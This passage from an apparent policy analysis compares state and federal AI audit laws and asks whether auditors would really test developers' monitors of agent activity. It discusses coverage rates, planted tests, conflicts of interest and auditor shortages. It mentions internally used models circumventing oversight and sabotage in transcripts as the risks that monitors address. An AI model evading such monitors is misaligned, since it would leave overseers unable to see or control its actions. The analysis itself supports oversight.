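| California SB 813 | No | The developer, if it wants an audit | Government Operations Agency | No, though an audit could include it |
| California AB 1405 | No | The developer, if it wants an audit | The same agency, by removing the auditor from the register | No, though an audit could include it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028, if revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer | Nobody: the audit rules require no licence | Only as far as the audit of compliance and internal controls requires |
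| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (proposed) | Yes, yearly, for large developers | The developer | Nobody: the audit rules require no licence | Only as far as the developer's framework covers it |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (proposed) | Yes, continuously, for very large developers | The developer, from the licensed IVOs | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Probably, because the IVO assesses "risk-monitoring" |
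| White House accord | It has promised to | The developer | Nobody | No |

### Testing the monitor or reading the paperwork

A compliance audit compares what a developer does with what it promised, so a developer can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. Suppose one company promises in its framework that its monitor reads 99% of agent activity, and another promises "automated monitoring where appropriate". If both monitors read 90%, the first company has broken its promise, while the second has kept its own and would still pass the audit at 50%.

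Illinois law makes it harder to leave monitors out of an audit entirely. A developer's framework must describe how it manages the risk that models used internally will circumvent oversight, and the auditor must give a detailed assessment of the developer's "internal controls", a phrase broad enough to include a monitor. A thorough auditor could use that requirement to insist on planting tests for the monitor to catch, but one who only read the monitoring policy and interviewed the manager in charge could still produce a report that seems to satisfy the law.

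The IVO assessment in the FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring a real test, because it covers whether the developer's risk-monitoring is adequate, not just whether it matches the framework. The bill doesn't define "risk-monitoring", so a developer could argue that it means the company's general process for tracking risks. But each IVO applying for a licence must submit a plan that includes its testing methods, and the Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary could therefore refuse a licence to any IVO that didn't plan to count sessions independently and plant tests.

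The bill's standard for "adequate" is a bigger problem. A developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO that considered a model very useful could accept a monitor that missed a tenth, or even half, of the model's activity. Two honest IVOs could also disagree completely about the same monitor because they valued the model differently. A minimum catch rate on planted tests would be much harder to dispute.

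Losing a licence may also be the only serious threat that IVOs would face. If PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* summarises the bill correctly, IVOs would have broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity would encourage more firms to apply for licences, but it would also remove the financial stake that Weil considers essential.

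None of these measures would ensure that the public learns about the missing tenth before the product launch. In Illinois, the developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law guarantees state officials only the redacted version. Under the federal bill, an IVO would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but only if it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A monitoring gap alone would seldom meet that test. A better rule would require the auditor to tell the authority directly, within a few days, whenever a monitor performed much worse than the developer had claimed.

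The federal bill could also replace the Illinois audits before they begin. Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the state laws that the bill's preemption clause is meant to override. Very large developers would then face a stricter check than the one Illinois plans. Smaller developers that met the bill's lower threshold would face only the compliance audit.

### Are there enough auditors?

Nobody appears to have published how many people evaluate frontier AI outside the companies that build it, or their total budget. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most of the expertise is still inside those companies. The teams whose size is public, such as Apollo's at OpenAI, have six people or fewer.

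If ten developers each needed a team of six all year, the 60 specialists would cost $30 million a year, even at $500,000 each including overheads. The industry can afford that, since Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $400 million a year in embedded evaluation. Computing could add a lot to the cost, since a single inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of it. An auditor without its own computing budget will keep relying on free credits from the company it examines.

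Finding 60 suitable people who are independent of the developers will be harder than paying them. Many will have to come from the developers, and Tech Policy Press points out that former employees often hold shares they can't sell yet. These auditors would lose money by delaying a launch, no matter who paid their fee. Illinois requires the audit report to disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. A licensing body could go further and bar auditors from auditing a former employer until they have sold their shares in it.

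In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) distinguishes between established audit firms, new entrants and publicly accredited bodies. The established firms could supply staff fastest, and AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its rules if they meet certain conditions. Accountants know how to check a count of sessions against server records but are less likely to recognise sabotage in a transcript, so they would probably need to hire or subcontract people who can.

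Evaluators already complain that they have too little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. More staff would help only partly, because the developer sets the schedule. A law could set a minimum period for each audit, but neither the Illinois audit rules nor the published summary of the federal bill includes one.

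Even with enough time, evaluators can measure some things much better than others. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether a test result applies outside the test's specific setting. Counting how many sessions a monitor reads avoids that problem. The first licensed audits could therefore establish a monitor's coverage fairly reliably, but any certificate that a model itself was safe would deserve much more doubt.
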